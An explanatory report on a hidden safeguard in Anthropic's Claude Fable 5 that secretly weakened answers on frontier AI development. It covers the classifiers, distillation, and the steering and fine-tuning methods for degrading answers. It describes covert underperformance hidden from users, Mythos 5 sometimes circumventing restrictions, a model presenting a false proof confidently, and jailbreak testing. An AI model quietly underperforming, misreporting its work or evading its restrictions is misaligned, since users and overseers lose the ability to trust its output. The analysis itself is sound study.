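# Claude Fable 5's safeguard on frontier AI development: what it restricted and why

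## Claude Fable 5 and the safeguards it launched with

On June 9, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable language model it had made generally available. The model included a safeguard that made it less helpful for building the most advanced language models, and at first users could not see when it was triggered. Researchers and developers protested, and late on June 10 Anthropic announced a visible replacement.

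### One model in two forms

Claude is Anthropic's family of large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Anthropic sorts the models into tiers. Opus was the top tier until April 2026, when the company introduced the Mythos class above it.

Anthropic did not release the first Mythos-class model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public. Its *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards, gives the model's hacking ability as the main reason. In testing, Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human guidance, a skill that could help defenders repair software or attackers break in. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited them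 to cybersecurity work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risk, did not require this. Some outsiders still agreed with the choice, including the software developer Simon Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Two months later, he objected to the restriction on AI development.

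By June, Anthropic considered its safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released one underlying model to the public as Fable 5 and, without the cybersecurity safeguards, to the Glasswing partners as Mythos 5. It also planned to let selected biologists use the model with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of September 1 shows that the company kept the arrangement of two versions for its next models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

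How much a user loses when a safeguard acts depends on how far Fable 5 was ahead of the model below it, Claude Opus 4.8. The testing firm Artificial Analysis put Fable 5 a modest four points above Opus 4.8 on its general index, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. But Anthropic reported in its launch post that the lead grew with the length and complexity of the task. The payments company Stripe, an early tester, used Fable 5 to make a change across a codebase of 50 million lines in one day, and estimated that the job would have taken a whole team more than two months. A user in the middle of a long engineering project might therefore notice the weaker model, though someone with a short question probably would not.

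### Classifiers, fallback and the three announced categories

Anthropic used classifiers for the restrictions in the launch post. These are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and replies during a conversation and sort them into permitted and restricted. When one of Fable 5's classifiers flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic presented this fallback as a far better experience than an outright refusal.

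Classifiers miss some dangerous requests and flag some harmless ones (false positives). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (June 30, 2026) describes how the company chose between these errors for cybersecurity. It deliberately set the classifier to block a band of requests that were probably harmless, so that only requests that looked very clearly safe got through. Anthropic called this band a safety margin and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin also limits the harm from jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get past safeguards, because a small breach tends to let through only the harmless requests inside the band.

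That caution inconvenienced ordinary users. On June 10, the question "What is protein?" triggered a fallback, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer.

The launch post listed cybersecurity first among its three categories. The classifiers covered writing exploits and the other steps of an attack, such as reconnaissance and movement through a network. With the classifiers on and no fallback, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's hacking tests, though nobody in those tests tried to evade the safeguards. An outside bug bounty, where people did try, ran for more than 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model respond as if the safeguards were absent. The UK's AI Security Institute, however, made progress towards one in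 a brief first round of testing.

The second category, biology and chemistry, was the broadest. Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but for Fable 5 it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports an exercise that helps to explain the change. Six teams, each with help from Mythos 5, designed a defence for crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Six teams is a small sample, but if the model can substitute for scarce expertise on a defensive problem, it may also do so on an offensive one.

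Anthropic said from the start that it hoped to narrow this category. In August it did so, cutting biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, this left Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development.

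Distillation was the third category. It needs a longer explanation, because people easily confuse it with the restriction that caused the protest.

Across all three, Anthropic estimated that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure came from early data and is an average over all users, so it is of little use for estimating the rate in any one profession. For example, a novelist might never have triggered a classifier, while a biochemist would have triggered one throughout most of the working day. The figure also includes both correct flags and false positives.

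### Distillation, and how it differs from asking for help

Distilling a model means training a second, usually weaker model on its answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic objected to competitors distilling Claude without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

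The requests in such a campaign can look ordinary. Anthropic's example is a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. One person sending that prompt wants some data analysed, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts amount to a training set. Anthropic says DeepSeek also had Claude write out the reasoning that might have led to finished answers, which gave DeepSeek worked examples for training a model to reason. To catch distillation, a developer has to look for volume and repetition across many accounts. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that newer defences cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%.

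Asking Claude for help building a model is different from distillation, which copies Claude's abilities. Suppose an engineer's training run keeps stalling when it spreads over several thousand chips, and the engineer asks Fable 5 to find the fault. The engineer gets repaired software. Claude's answers need never enter the new model's training data, and the new model need not resemble Claude. A single request like this can be valuable, and its subject is enough to identify it, without a pattern across accounts. A classifier that looks for mass copying would have no basis for flagging it.

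Anthropic worried that distillation would let other developers reach nearly the same capabilities and release them without adequate safeguards. The same worry applies to a competitor who reaches them with Claude's engineering help, and Anthropic had a restriction for that case too.

### The category missing from the launch post

The launch post covered only cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Anthropic disclosed the fourth category, frontier LLM development ("frontier" here means at the leading edge of what models can do), on page 13 of the system card, in Section 1.5. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) gives the card's length as 319 pages. The card's executive summary gave biology and cybersecurity as its examples of restricted fields. Two later sections, on the risks from misaligned models and on model welfare, also mentioned the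 new safeguard.

Anthropic published the restriction on the day of release, and the launch post referred readers to the system card for the company's wider set of safeguards. But a customer who read only the post would have thought that there were three restricted subjects and that a notice would appear whenever a restriction applied. The 5% figure could not have corrected this impression, because it counted only fallbacks and the hidden version of the fourth safeguard did not use fallback. Any session that safeguard weakened would have been counted in the 95% in which, according to the post, Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

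Anthropic's examples of the restricted work were pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and the design of machine-learning accelerators.

### How developers build a frontier model

The work starts with data. Anthropic trained Fable 5 on public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It fetched pages with its own web crawler, then removed duplicates and filtered what was left. A data pipeline is the software that does this and feeds the result to the training run in the right mixture. It has to handle trillions of words, and mistakes in it are hard to spot because their effect appears much later, when the model turns out slightly worse than it should be.

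Pretraining comes next and is usually the most expensive stage. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, its error on that token is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows as p falls. After each batch of text, the training program adjusts every weight slightly to lower the average error. With enough text, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help it predict the next token.

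The amount of arithmetic explains why the job needs so many chips. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token. Anthropic has not published Fable 5's size, so take an invented model with 500 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens of text:

6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ operations

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 3,600 years to do this, and 16,000 of them working together perfectly would need about 80 days.

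Distributed training infrastructure is the engineering that gets the chips to work together almost perfectly. A model of this size does not fit in one chip's memory, so engineers split its weights over many chips. They also give different groups of chips different batches of text and combine the resulting corrections to the weights at every step. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and a slow link can leave thousands of them idle. Some machines fail mid-run, so the software has to save its progress and recover without losing days of work. A laboratory that does this badly may get half as much training from the same hardware as one that does it well.

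The chips are accelerators, which perform enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once, whereas an ordinary processor handles many kinds of task in turn. This arithmetic is most of the work in training. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best-known accelerators, and Google designs its own. Better accelerators make later training runs cheaper or allow them to be larger.

After pretraining, a model can continue a text but is not yet a dependable assistant. Developers turn it into one through post-training. They train it further on examples of good answers, and they give it tasks, score its attempts, and adjust its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Anthropic also uses this stage to instil the values in Claude's constitution, its document about how the model should behave.

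Much of this is long, difficult software engineering, the kind of work in which Fable 5 had its largest lead over earlier models.

### Timeline

- April 7, 2026: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and limits it to Project Glasswing partners.
- June 9: Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The system card describes the hidden version of the frontier LLM development safeguard.
- June 10: Late in the evening, Anthropic announces that it will make the safeguard visible.
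- June 11: Anthropic revises the system card to describe the visible version.
- June 12: Anthropic suspends both models for all users after a US export control order.
- July 1: Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5.

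## Which requests the safeguard covered

In the system card of June 9, Anthropic wrote that it limited Claude's effectiveness for "requests targeting frontier LLM development", such as work on pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and machine-learning accelerator design. Willison copied out this wording before Anthropic revised it. In the revised card of June 11, Anthropic kept the examples and wrote that its classifiers "narrowly target" such work.

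Anthropic changed its description of what the safeguard would leave alone more than its description of what it targeted. At first it promised to leave alone "the vast majority of coding work". AI research is a small part of all coding, so Anthropic could have kept that promise while weakening its help with most AI research. In the revised card, it made the much stronger promise that the safeguard should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

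Anthropic did not say in either version where the frontier begins. It listed only subjects, which come up at every scale, and set no threshold for computing, number of weights or budget. A student who trains a small model on eight chips also has a data pipeline and has to split the work between chips. The classifier has to distinguish the student from a leading laboratory by details such as the size of the model or the number of machines, which a request may not include.

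Anthropic has since described the category in two other ways. *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers who use Claude through its programming interface (API), describes it as covering requests that "could help with the development of competing AI models". Read literally, this is wider than the system card's description, because a competing model need not be at the frontier. The description for ordinary users, in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, is narrower. By the autumn it referred to "a narrow set" of tasks, such as distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and kernel development for certain non-standard chips. The list no longer included pretraining pipelines, but the safeguard may still cover them because Anthropic offered the list only as examples.

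### What an engineer would ask for

An engineer building a pretraining pipeline might ask Fable 5 to remove near-duplicates from ten billion web pages. Checking every pair of pages would take about 5 × 10¹⁹ comparisons, which is too many to be practical. The usual method gives each page a short numerical signature, built so that similar pages tend to share parts of it, and compares only pages whose signatures overlap. The engineer still has to decide how similar two pages must be to count as duplicates, and needs code that runs across thousands of machines without losing or repeating data. They might also ask for a filter that catches low-quality pages, or for advice on how much computer code to include in the training data.

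A frontier laboratory cares about these choices because it can afford very few full-size training runs. It tests filters and mixtures on small models, hoping the results will carry over to the large one. If Fable 5 helps it find a better filter, it gets a better model for the same money.

The first problem in distributed training is memory. In a common setup, training takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the program also stores a correction for each weight and running averages of past corrections. A model with a trillion weights therefore needs about 16 terabytes, and an accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold one two-hundredth of that, with no room left for the text. Engineers can shard a model (split it over many chips) between layers, so that the chips work like stations on an assembly line, or within a layer, so that several chips share one multiplication. The first method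 tends to make chips sit idle, and the second requires them to exchange data constantly. Large runs usually combine the two, and an engineer might ask Fable 5 for the best combination on a particular cluster.

The engineer might also ask for software that keeps working when machines fail. If a chip fails once every five years on average, a cluster of 16,000 chips has a failure about every three hours. In a cluster this size, raising the useful work from 35% to 40% of the chips' theoretical maximum adds as much computing as about 2,300 more chips.

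An engineer designing an AI accelerator might ask Fable 5 to write the code that describes a multiplication unit, or to help balance arithmetic speed against memory bandwidth. A chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second but fetch only 3 × 10¹² bytes a second has to perform more than 300 operations on each byte it fetches, or part of it sits idle. A new design can take years to reach a data centre, but a laboratory that spends billions on chips can design its own to lower the cost of all its later training runs and depend less on Nvidia.

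Anthropic later added kernel development to the list. A kernel is a small program that performs one calculation, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, on a particular kind of accelerator. Kernels connect the training software to the chip. Nvidia supplies well-tuned kernels for its own chips, but a laboratory that uses less common chips may have to write its own, and poor kernels can waste much of the hardware's capacity. Anthropic does not name the chips it considers non-standard.

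All of the launch examples concern pretraining, large clusters or hardware. Anthropic did not mention post-training, although frontier laboratories put much work into it. It is unclear from the wording whether a request to set up post-training for a very large model would count as frontier LLM development.

### The estimate of 0.03% of traffic

Anthropic estimated in the original card that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It did not define "traffic", which could mean requests, conversations or tokens. The choice makes a large difference, because a coding agent that works overnight on a training system may use as many tokens as thousands of short chats.

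Jonathon Ready, a software developer whose June 9 blog post drew Willison's attention to the safeguard, misread the 0.03% figure as a share of developers. Fortune (2026) correctly reported it as a share of traffic.

The safeguard could affect much more than 0.03% of requests from the organisations concerned. Suppose that traffic means requests, that all the affected requests came from exactly 0.1% of organisations, and that each of these organisations sent an average number of requests. The safeguard would then affect 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). AI developers probably use Claude far more than the average customer. If they sent 20 times the average number of requests, the share would fall to 1.5%, which is still 50 times 0.03%.

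The estimate was a forecast for the hidden version of the safeguard. Anthropic announced the visible version through ClaudeDevs, its account for developers. It wrote that hidden safeguards could be targeted more narrowly, with very few false positives, and that making the safeguard visible would mean more false positives while it improved the classifiers. Anthropic gave no new traffic figure in the announcement and removed the old figure from the revised section of the card. The share of requests that the safeguard affected probably rose in June, by an unknown amount.

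### The much wider ban in the terms of service

In both versions of the card, Anthropic described the safeguard partly as a way to enforce its terms of service, which cover far more than frontier work and already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models.

Individuals who use the Claude apps agree to Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which prohibit using Claude to develop anything that competes with Anthropic's services, including "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, the terms prohibit a hobbyist from asking Claude to help train a spam filter. The ban could also be read as applying only to models that compete with Claude, but the word "any" makes that reading harder to defend.

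Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* prohibit businesses and API customers from building a competing product or service, "including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic approves. The restriction covers competing models rather than "any" models, so a company's spam filter is presumably allowed. Customers also may not help a third party do what the terms prohibit.

Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives some guidance on what counts as competing. It deals with training a model on Claude's answers, not with engineering help, so it is only a partial guide to the safeguard. Anthropic permits customers to train tools for sentiment analysis, summarisation and semantic search (search by meaning), among others, but prohibits general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation. It also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets", which is hard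 to reconcile with the permitted list, because a customer who trains a sentiment tool on reviews that Claude has labelled positive or negative is using Claude's labels as training targets.

The terms also differ from the safeguard in that they depend on what the customer is building, while the classifier responds to the subject of the request. An engineer at a rival laboratory who asks Fable 5 to design the chat window for a competing assistant breaks the terms but would not trigger the safeguard, because the request is about web design.

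The safeguard also covered some requests that the terms may allow. A chip does not compete with Claude, so a chip company that wants help designing an accelerator may not be breaking the terms, yet accelerator design is one of Anthropic's three examples. Anthropic could argue that a company selling chips to a rival laboratory is helping a third party to compete, but that would be a very broad reading of the clause. Enforcing the terms therefore explains most, but not quite all, of the safeguard's scope.

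### Requests near the boundary

The table orders requests from clearly covered to clearly not covered. "Documented" means that Anthropic has named that kind of work, not that anyone has published the result of sending that exact request.

| Request to Fable 5 | Likely outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Shard a trillion-weight training run over thousands of chips | Flagged | Documented: an example in both versions of the system card |
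| Write a training kernel for an unusual accelerator | Flagged for some chips | Documented: an example in the later help article |
| Build the data pipeline for a safety pretraining experiment | Could go either way | Guess |
| Fine-tune an open model on a company's documents | Not flagged, unless the job is very large | Guess |
| Train a tool that interprets an open model's internal activity | Probably not flagged | Guess |
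| Debug the reranker in Ready's travel app | Probably not flagged | Guess: Ready reported no actual flag |
| Call an existing model from an app | Not flagged | Follows from the wording: no model development involved |

Safety pretraining is the hardest of these to judge. Researchers train a model from scratch on text that they have filtered or rewritten, for example to leave out instructions for making weapons, and then test whether the model behaves better. The engineer is asking for a pretraining pipeline, which was the first of Anthropic's examples, but the model is usually small and Anthropic shares the purpose. A classifier would flag the request if it judged by subject alone, but would allow it if it took scale into account.

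Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. A company might download an open model, whose weights anyone can use, and train it on past customer questions. On a single machine, this has little in common with frontier work. If the model has 400 billion weights and the training runs on 256 chips, much of the code is the same as for pretraining, and the safeguard is more likely to flag the request. Even if the request isn't flagged, the company might still break the terms of service if the result is a general chatbot that competes with Claude.

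Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it works. One of them might ask Fable 5 for code that records the internal activity of an open model and trains a second, much smaller network to find patterns in it. This is research on a finished model, so the safeguard's wording should allow it. The safeguard could still apply to it by mistake, because the project may also contain code for running a large model on many chips.

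Anthropic tells users that the classifiers check files, web search results and anything else the model reads, as well as the user's latest message, so material that the user never typed can cause a block. A researcher who asks Fable 5 to correct the spelling in a project's instructions could in principle trigger the safeguard because the same folder contains training code.

Ready had trained two models for a small travel app called Wanderfugl. One was an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The other was a reranker, which re-sorts an initial batch of search results to put the best matches first. Many ordinary companies build both, and neither is a frontier language model. Anthropic's list of permitted uses also includes semantic search, even for tools trained on Claude's own answers, so the safeguard should not have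 affected this work. Ready did not claim that it had, but complained that Anthropic had drawn no clear line and that, with the hidden version, a developer who got a bad answer could not tell whether the safeguard was the cause.

Ready also argued that the line would become harder to draw, because techniques move from AI laboratories into ordinary products. Ready gave the example of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, which had been frontier research five years earlier and which Ready was now fine-tuning for a travel startup. This is a good argument against a fixed list of restricted techniques. It is a weaker argument against restricting frontier work in general, because work that has become ordinary is no longer at the frontier. But developers like Ready would benefit from that distinction only if Anthropic kept updating the classifier, and Anthropic acknowledges in its API guide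 that "benign machine learning work can also trigger this category".

### How a rare target leads to wrong flags

How often a flag is wrong depends heavily on how rare the target is. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose Fable 5 receives 10 million requests, and 1,000 of them are truly frontier LLM development. The classifier flags 3,000 requests, which is 0.03% of the total, the same share as in Anthropic's launch estimate. It catches 900 of the 1,000 real targets. The other 2,100 flags are mistakes, and the precision, the share of flags that are correct, is low:

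900 ÷ 3,000 = 30%

Most of this classifier's flags are wrong because permitted requests outnumber the targets by about 10,000 to one. It is good by other measures, catching 90% of the targets and wrongly flagging only about one permitted request in 4,800. To reach 90% precision while catching the same 900 targets, it could wrongly flag only 100 permitted requests, or one in 100,000.

The same 0.03% could also reflect a much better result. If 3,000 of the 10 million requests were frontier work, and the classifier caught 2,700 of them and wrongly flagged 300 other requests, its precision would be 90%. The launch estimate alone is not enough to tell these cases apart.

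Anthropic's later statements do not settle it either. In the revised card, Anthropic wrote that it had prioritized robustness and coverage so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner, and that it would work on precision afterwards. By September it counted frontier LLM development among the categories with low volumes of false positives. But precision can still be low when false positives are few. In the first example, only 2,100 of 10 million requests are wrongly flagged, yet they make up 70% of all flags.

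At launch, Anthropic also expected the affected traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Random mistakes would be spread across all organisations roughly in proportion to their use of Claude, so the flags presumably followed something about the work done there. That is encouraging, but mistakes can also be concentrated in a few organisations. For example, requests from a university group that pretrains small models look far more like a frontier laboratory's than a novelist's requests do. If all 2,100 mistakes in the first example fell on 50,000 requests from groups like this, 4.2% of their requests would be wrongly flagged, 200 times the average rate.

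## How the first version weakened answers without telling users

When the hidden version flagged a harmless request, the user couldn't see the mistake, because a weakened answer looked like any other answer from Fable 5. The visible version lets users see the mistake, so they can report it or try another model.

Anthropic described the mechanism in one paragraph of the original system card and removed that paragraph two days later. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz preserved it in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

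### One request, step by step

The engineer from the earlier example, whose training run stalls when it spreads across several thousand chips, gives Fable 5 the logs and asks for the cause.

Software first checks whether the request belongs to the restricted category. Anthropic did not describe the detector it used for the hidden version, but that detector may have worked like the one it uses for cybersecurity. There, Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe, a simple test on the model's internal activity, and sends anything suspicious to a separate language model for a closer look.

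Under the hidden version, Fable 5 still answered the engineer's request, but Anthropic's software weakened the answer by altering either the text the model read or its internal calculations. The engineer received the answer without a notice. If the request had been about hacking, Opus 4.8 would have taken over and a notice would have appeared.

The full-strength model might have traced the stalls to one faulty network link. The weakened model might suggest checking the network, sending less data between chips and timing each stage of the run. This is sensible advice, but the engineer could spend a day following it without finding the faulty link.

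In the paragraph that Mowshowitz preserved, Anthropic gave prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) as examples of how it might weaken an answer. A developer can switch any of these on for one request and off for the next. They differ in how well they can weaken one skill without damaging others.

### Prompt modification

The user's message is only part of the text a language model reads. The text usually begins with instructions from the developer, which the user does not see. Prompt modification means adding to this text or rewriting it before the model reads it, without changing the model's weights. Anthropic published no wording, but its software could have added a line such as "Give only general advice about distributed training", or removed useful detail from the engineer's question.

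This method is easy to limit to particular requests because its instructions are written in ordinary language and can name a subject and list exceptions. If the engineer also asks Fable 5 to correct the spelling in a report, the model can do that properly and still be vague about the network.

A hidden instruction works only if the model follows it. When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5, it found that the model sometimes interpreted instructions permissively or got around restrictions to finish a task. It might treat an instruction to hold back the same way. The model might also reveal the hidden instruction to a user who asks about its instructions.

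### Steering vectors

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called an activation. Some directions in the space of these lists correspond to ideas or habits, such as anger or a formal tone. To steer the model, a developer picks a direction v and adds a multiple of it to the activation h:

h′ = h + αv

A common way to find v is to collect two sets of text that differ mainly in one respect, such as careful and careless engineering answers. The developer runs the model on both sets, averages the activations for each, and subtracts the careful average from the careless one. The resulting vector points from careful towards careless.

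The number α controls the strength. If v has length 1, the activation moves by α in that direction. A negative α pushes the model the other way, which here means towards more careful answers. If α is too large, the text usually becomes incoherent.

Side effects arise because directions overlap. Take another direction u, also of length 1, that corresponds to some other skill. Steering along v changes the activation's position along u as well:

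h′·u = h·u + α(v·u)

If the overlap v·u is 0.3 and α is 4, the model moves 1.2 units along u, the direction for a skill nobody meant to change. Fixing a stalled training run has much in common with fixing any other large program, so a vector that weakens one skill would probably weaken the other somewhat.

In research on Mythos 5, Anthropic steered the model away from awareness of being graded, and the way it communicated in coding tasks also changed. The awareness may have been causing the old style, which would make the change a real finding rather than a side effect of overlapping directions. Either way, changing one internal property also changed another kind of behaviour.

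It is also hard to know what a vector represents. A critic quoted by Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos* objects that Anthropic found its emotion vectors by having a model write stories about characters with those emotions. The critic noticed that Fable 5's classifiers seemed to react to what looked like real anger from the model but not to anger it was acting out. This is an informal observation from a few users, but a vector for weak engineering help could have the same problem. Texts about careless engineers might yield a direction that makes the model write about carelessness without making its own code worse.

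Steering can therefore be timed precisely, but its effects are much less targeted. While the vector is on, it alters every token, including those in the spelling corrections. Its advantage is that it adds no text that the model could repeat to the user.

### Parameter-efficient fine-tuning

Much of a model's calculation consists of multiplying activations by large tables of weights. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of these weights. PEFT trains a much smaller set and leaves the rest fixed. In its best-known form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer keeps a weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

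W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Together they contain

2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536 weights,

or about 0.4% of the number in W. When an activation x arrives, the model computes Wx + B(Ax). A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to eight, and B spreads those eight back over 4,096. Everything the developer teaches this part of the model has to fit through the eight numbers in the middle.

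The small size is useful for a safeguard that rarely applies, because Anthropic could keep one copy of W for all its users and add the B(Ax) part only for flagged requests, instead of running a second complete model.

To weaken Fable 5 this way, Anthropic could train B and A on a mix of frontier development requests paired with mediocre answers and other requests paired with good ones. Training can then teach the model which subjects should get worse answers as well as how to give them, so the added part has almost no effect on a spelling correction. In theory, this makes PEFT the most selective way to change the model itself.

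The training may affect more than the developer intended. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes an experiment with a rank-64 LoRA on OLMo-3 7B, a small open model. The researchers tested whether they could remove unwanted behaviours by filtering out the training examples that seemed responsible. This mostly worked poorly. Many behaviours came bundled together as a persona, and training on enough of them taught the model the others, even without a clear relationship between them. Refusal was an exception.

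The experiment tested unwanted habits rather than technical skill, and it used a far less capable model than Fable 5. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that a developer can teach a model to be mediocre at one kind of engineering without affecting anything else. The exception for refusal also suggests that it may be easier to train a model to decline a subject without side effects than to train it to handle the subject slightly badly.

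Fine-tuning also tends to suppress a skill without erasing it, so a little further training can often bring it back. Fable 5's users could not retrain the model, but an unusual prompt of a kind the fine-tuning had not covered might still have drawn out the skill.

### What Anthropic did not publish

Anthropic did not disclose which method it used. It gave the three only as examples, so it may have combined them or used something else. In the welfare section of the revised card, Anthropic describes the hidden version as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and reports that Mythos 5, when interviewed, brought up Fable 5's modifications as an example of changes to its internals. That fits steering or PEFT better than prompt modification, which doesn't change the internals, though Anthropic may also have used a hidden prompt.

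Anthropic also did not publish how much the safeguard reduced performance, or any test of whether it worked. One of its existing tests would have been suitable. In it, a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5 achieved an average speedup of about 70 times, and Opus 4.8 about 33 times. Anthropic could have run the same test on Fable 5 with the hidden safeguard forced on. A result near 70 would have meant that the safeguard did little, and a result near 33 would have meant that it reduced performance about as much as fallback to Opus 4.8.

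The original card said only that Anthropic expected the interventions to have "minimal behavioral impact on the model except to limit its effectiveness" in frontier LLM development. It gave no figure for the loss of effectiveness, so answers could have been anything from slightly less polished to nearly useless. The limits of steering and PEFT make it hard to confine the effect to frontier LLM development, and Anthropic gave outsiders no evidence that it had succeeded.

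### A weaker answer, a wrong answer and a refusal

Many critics described the safeguard as sabotage. Ready wrote in the title of the June 9 post that Fable 5 was allowed to "sabotage your app", and Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Wired's headline, which Willison (2026) also used as the title of a post, was *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Fortune was more careful and wrote of a "deliberately weakened answer".

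These words describe different things, and the difference matters to the engineer with the stalled training run.

| Response | What the engineer gets | Whether the engineer can tell |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No help from Fable 5 | Yes |
| Fallback | The best answer Opus 4.8 can give | Yes, from the notice |
| Hidden weakening | A less useful answer from Fable 5 | Not from a single answer |
| Sabotage | An answer that is wrong on purpose | Only by finding the error |

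Anthropic announced that the safeguard would weaken answers without telling users when it did so. In the original card, it added that "Claude will still respond helpfully to user requests", which is hard to reconcile with planting bugs. Many readers probably never saw that sentence, because Ready, Willison and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert all published excerpts that stop before it. Lambert's appeared in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. He nevertheless distinguished weakening from sabotage. He called a model that gets less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned AI", and described silent manipulation of a workplace as a possible next step that he said Anthropic had not taken.

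None of these critics documented an inserted bug or even a weakened answer. Ready complained that developers could not tell what had caused a bad answer, and that complaint holds even if Anthropic never planted an error.

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence, because the weakening would have been very hard to detect. If it cut the share of correct answers from 80% to 60%, a tester would need about 80 graded answers with the safeguard on and 80 with it off to have a good chance of noticing by the usual statistical standards. For a drop from 80% to 75%, the tester would need about 1,100 of each. Outsiders also had no way to know when the safeguard was on, and Anthropic replaced it within days.

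Weakening a model's answers can also make them wrong, even if nobody intends that. In one example from the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave the model an algebraic inequality that has no proof. The model fell back on a trivial special case, reworked it 56 times, and then confidently presented an incorrect proof. If the hidden safeguard made a problem slightly too hard for Fable 5, the model might have done something similar with an engineer's code.

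An accidental bug can do an engineer as much harm as a planted one. But a saboteur would choose errors that pass the obvious tests, while a weakened model makes mistakes wherever the work is too hard for it. Ordinary testing should therefore catch more of the weakened model's mistakes. The evidence supports the fear of unexplained bad answers much better than the fear of deliberate traps.

The hidden version was also in tension with Anthropic's own risk assessment, as Mowshowitz noticed too. One danger Anthropic assesses is that a misaligned Claude might undermine research at other AI developers. Under the hidden version, Anthropic deliberately made Claude less useful for some of that research without telling the people doing it. Anthropic chose this restriction and disclosed its existence, whereas a misaligned model would be acting against its developer's wishes, but a researcher using Claude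 could not easily tell the two cases apart. The original card had a footnote about the alignment of models running under the safeguard, which Anthropic deleted as no longer relevant after switching to the visible version.

### Apparent distress and the model's objections

Anthropic also examined how the safeguard affected the model. It assesses "model welfare" because it considers the moral status of language models uncertain. These assessments cover a model's behaviour, stated preferences and internal activity. They do not establish whether the model feels anything, so "apparent distress" here means signs that would suggest distress in a person.

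According to Anthropic, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in Mythos 5. Anthropic compared this behaviour to "answer thrashing", which it had described in the card for Mythos Preview. A thrashing model tries to write one word, writes another, notices the mistake and tries again, often failing in the same way and expressing anger or distress. Anthropic estimated that this happened in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts. On average across 40 examples, it found that internal signals associated with stubbornness and outrage rose at the first wrong word and subsided when the model recovered, while signals associated with calm and contentment did the reverse. The model usually recovered, but sometimes it gave up and returned something like an empty list.

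Anthropic did not explain why the prototypes had this effect. The prototypes may have made each step of the model's reasoning worse without weakening its ability to detect bad steps, so it kept rejecting its own work.

Anthropic then tracked distress through outward signs and internal probes, and found that the launched version of the safeguard caused no increase compared with the model without it. It published no figures for this comparison. The measures should have picked up any frequent loops of failure, so users probably got coherent answers of lower quality rather than visible breakdowns.

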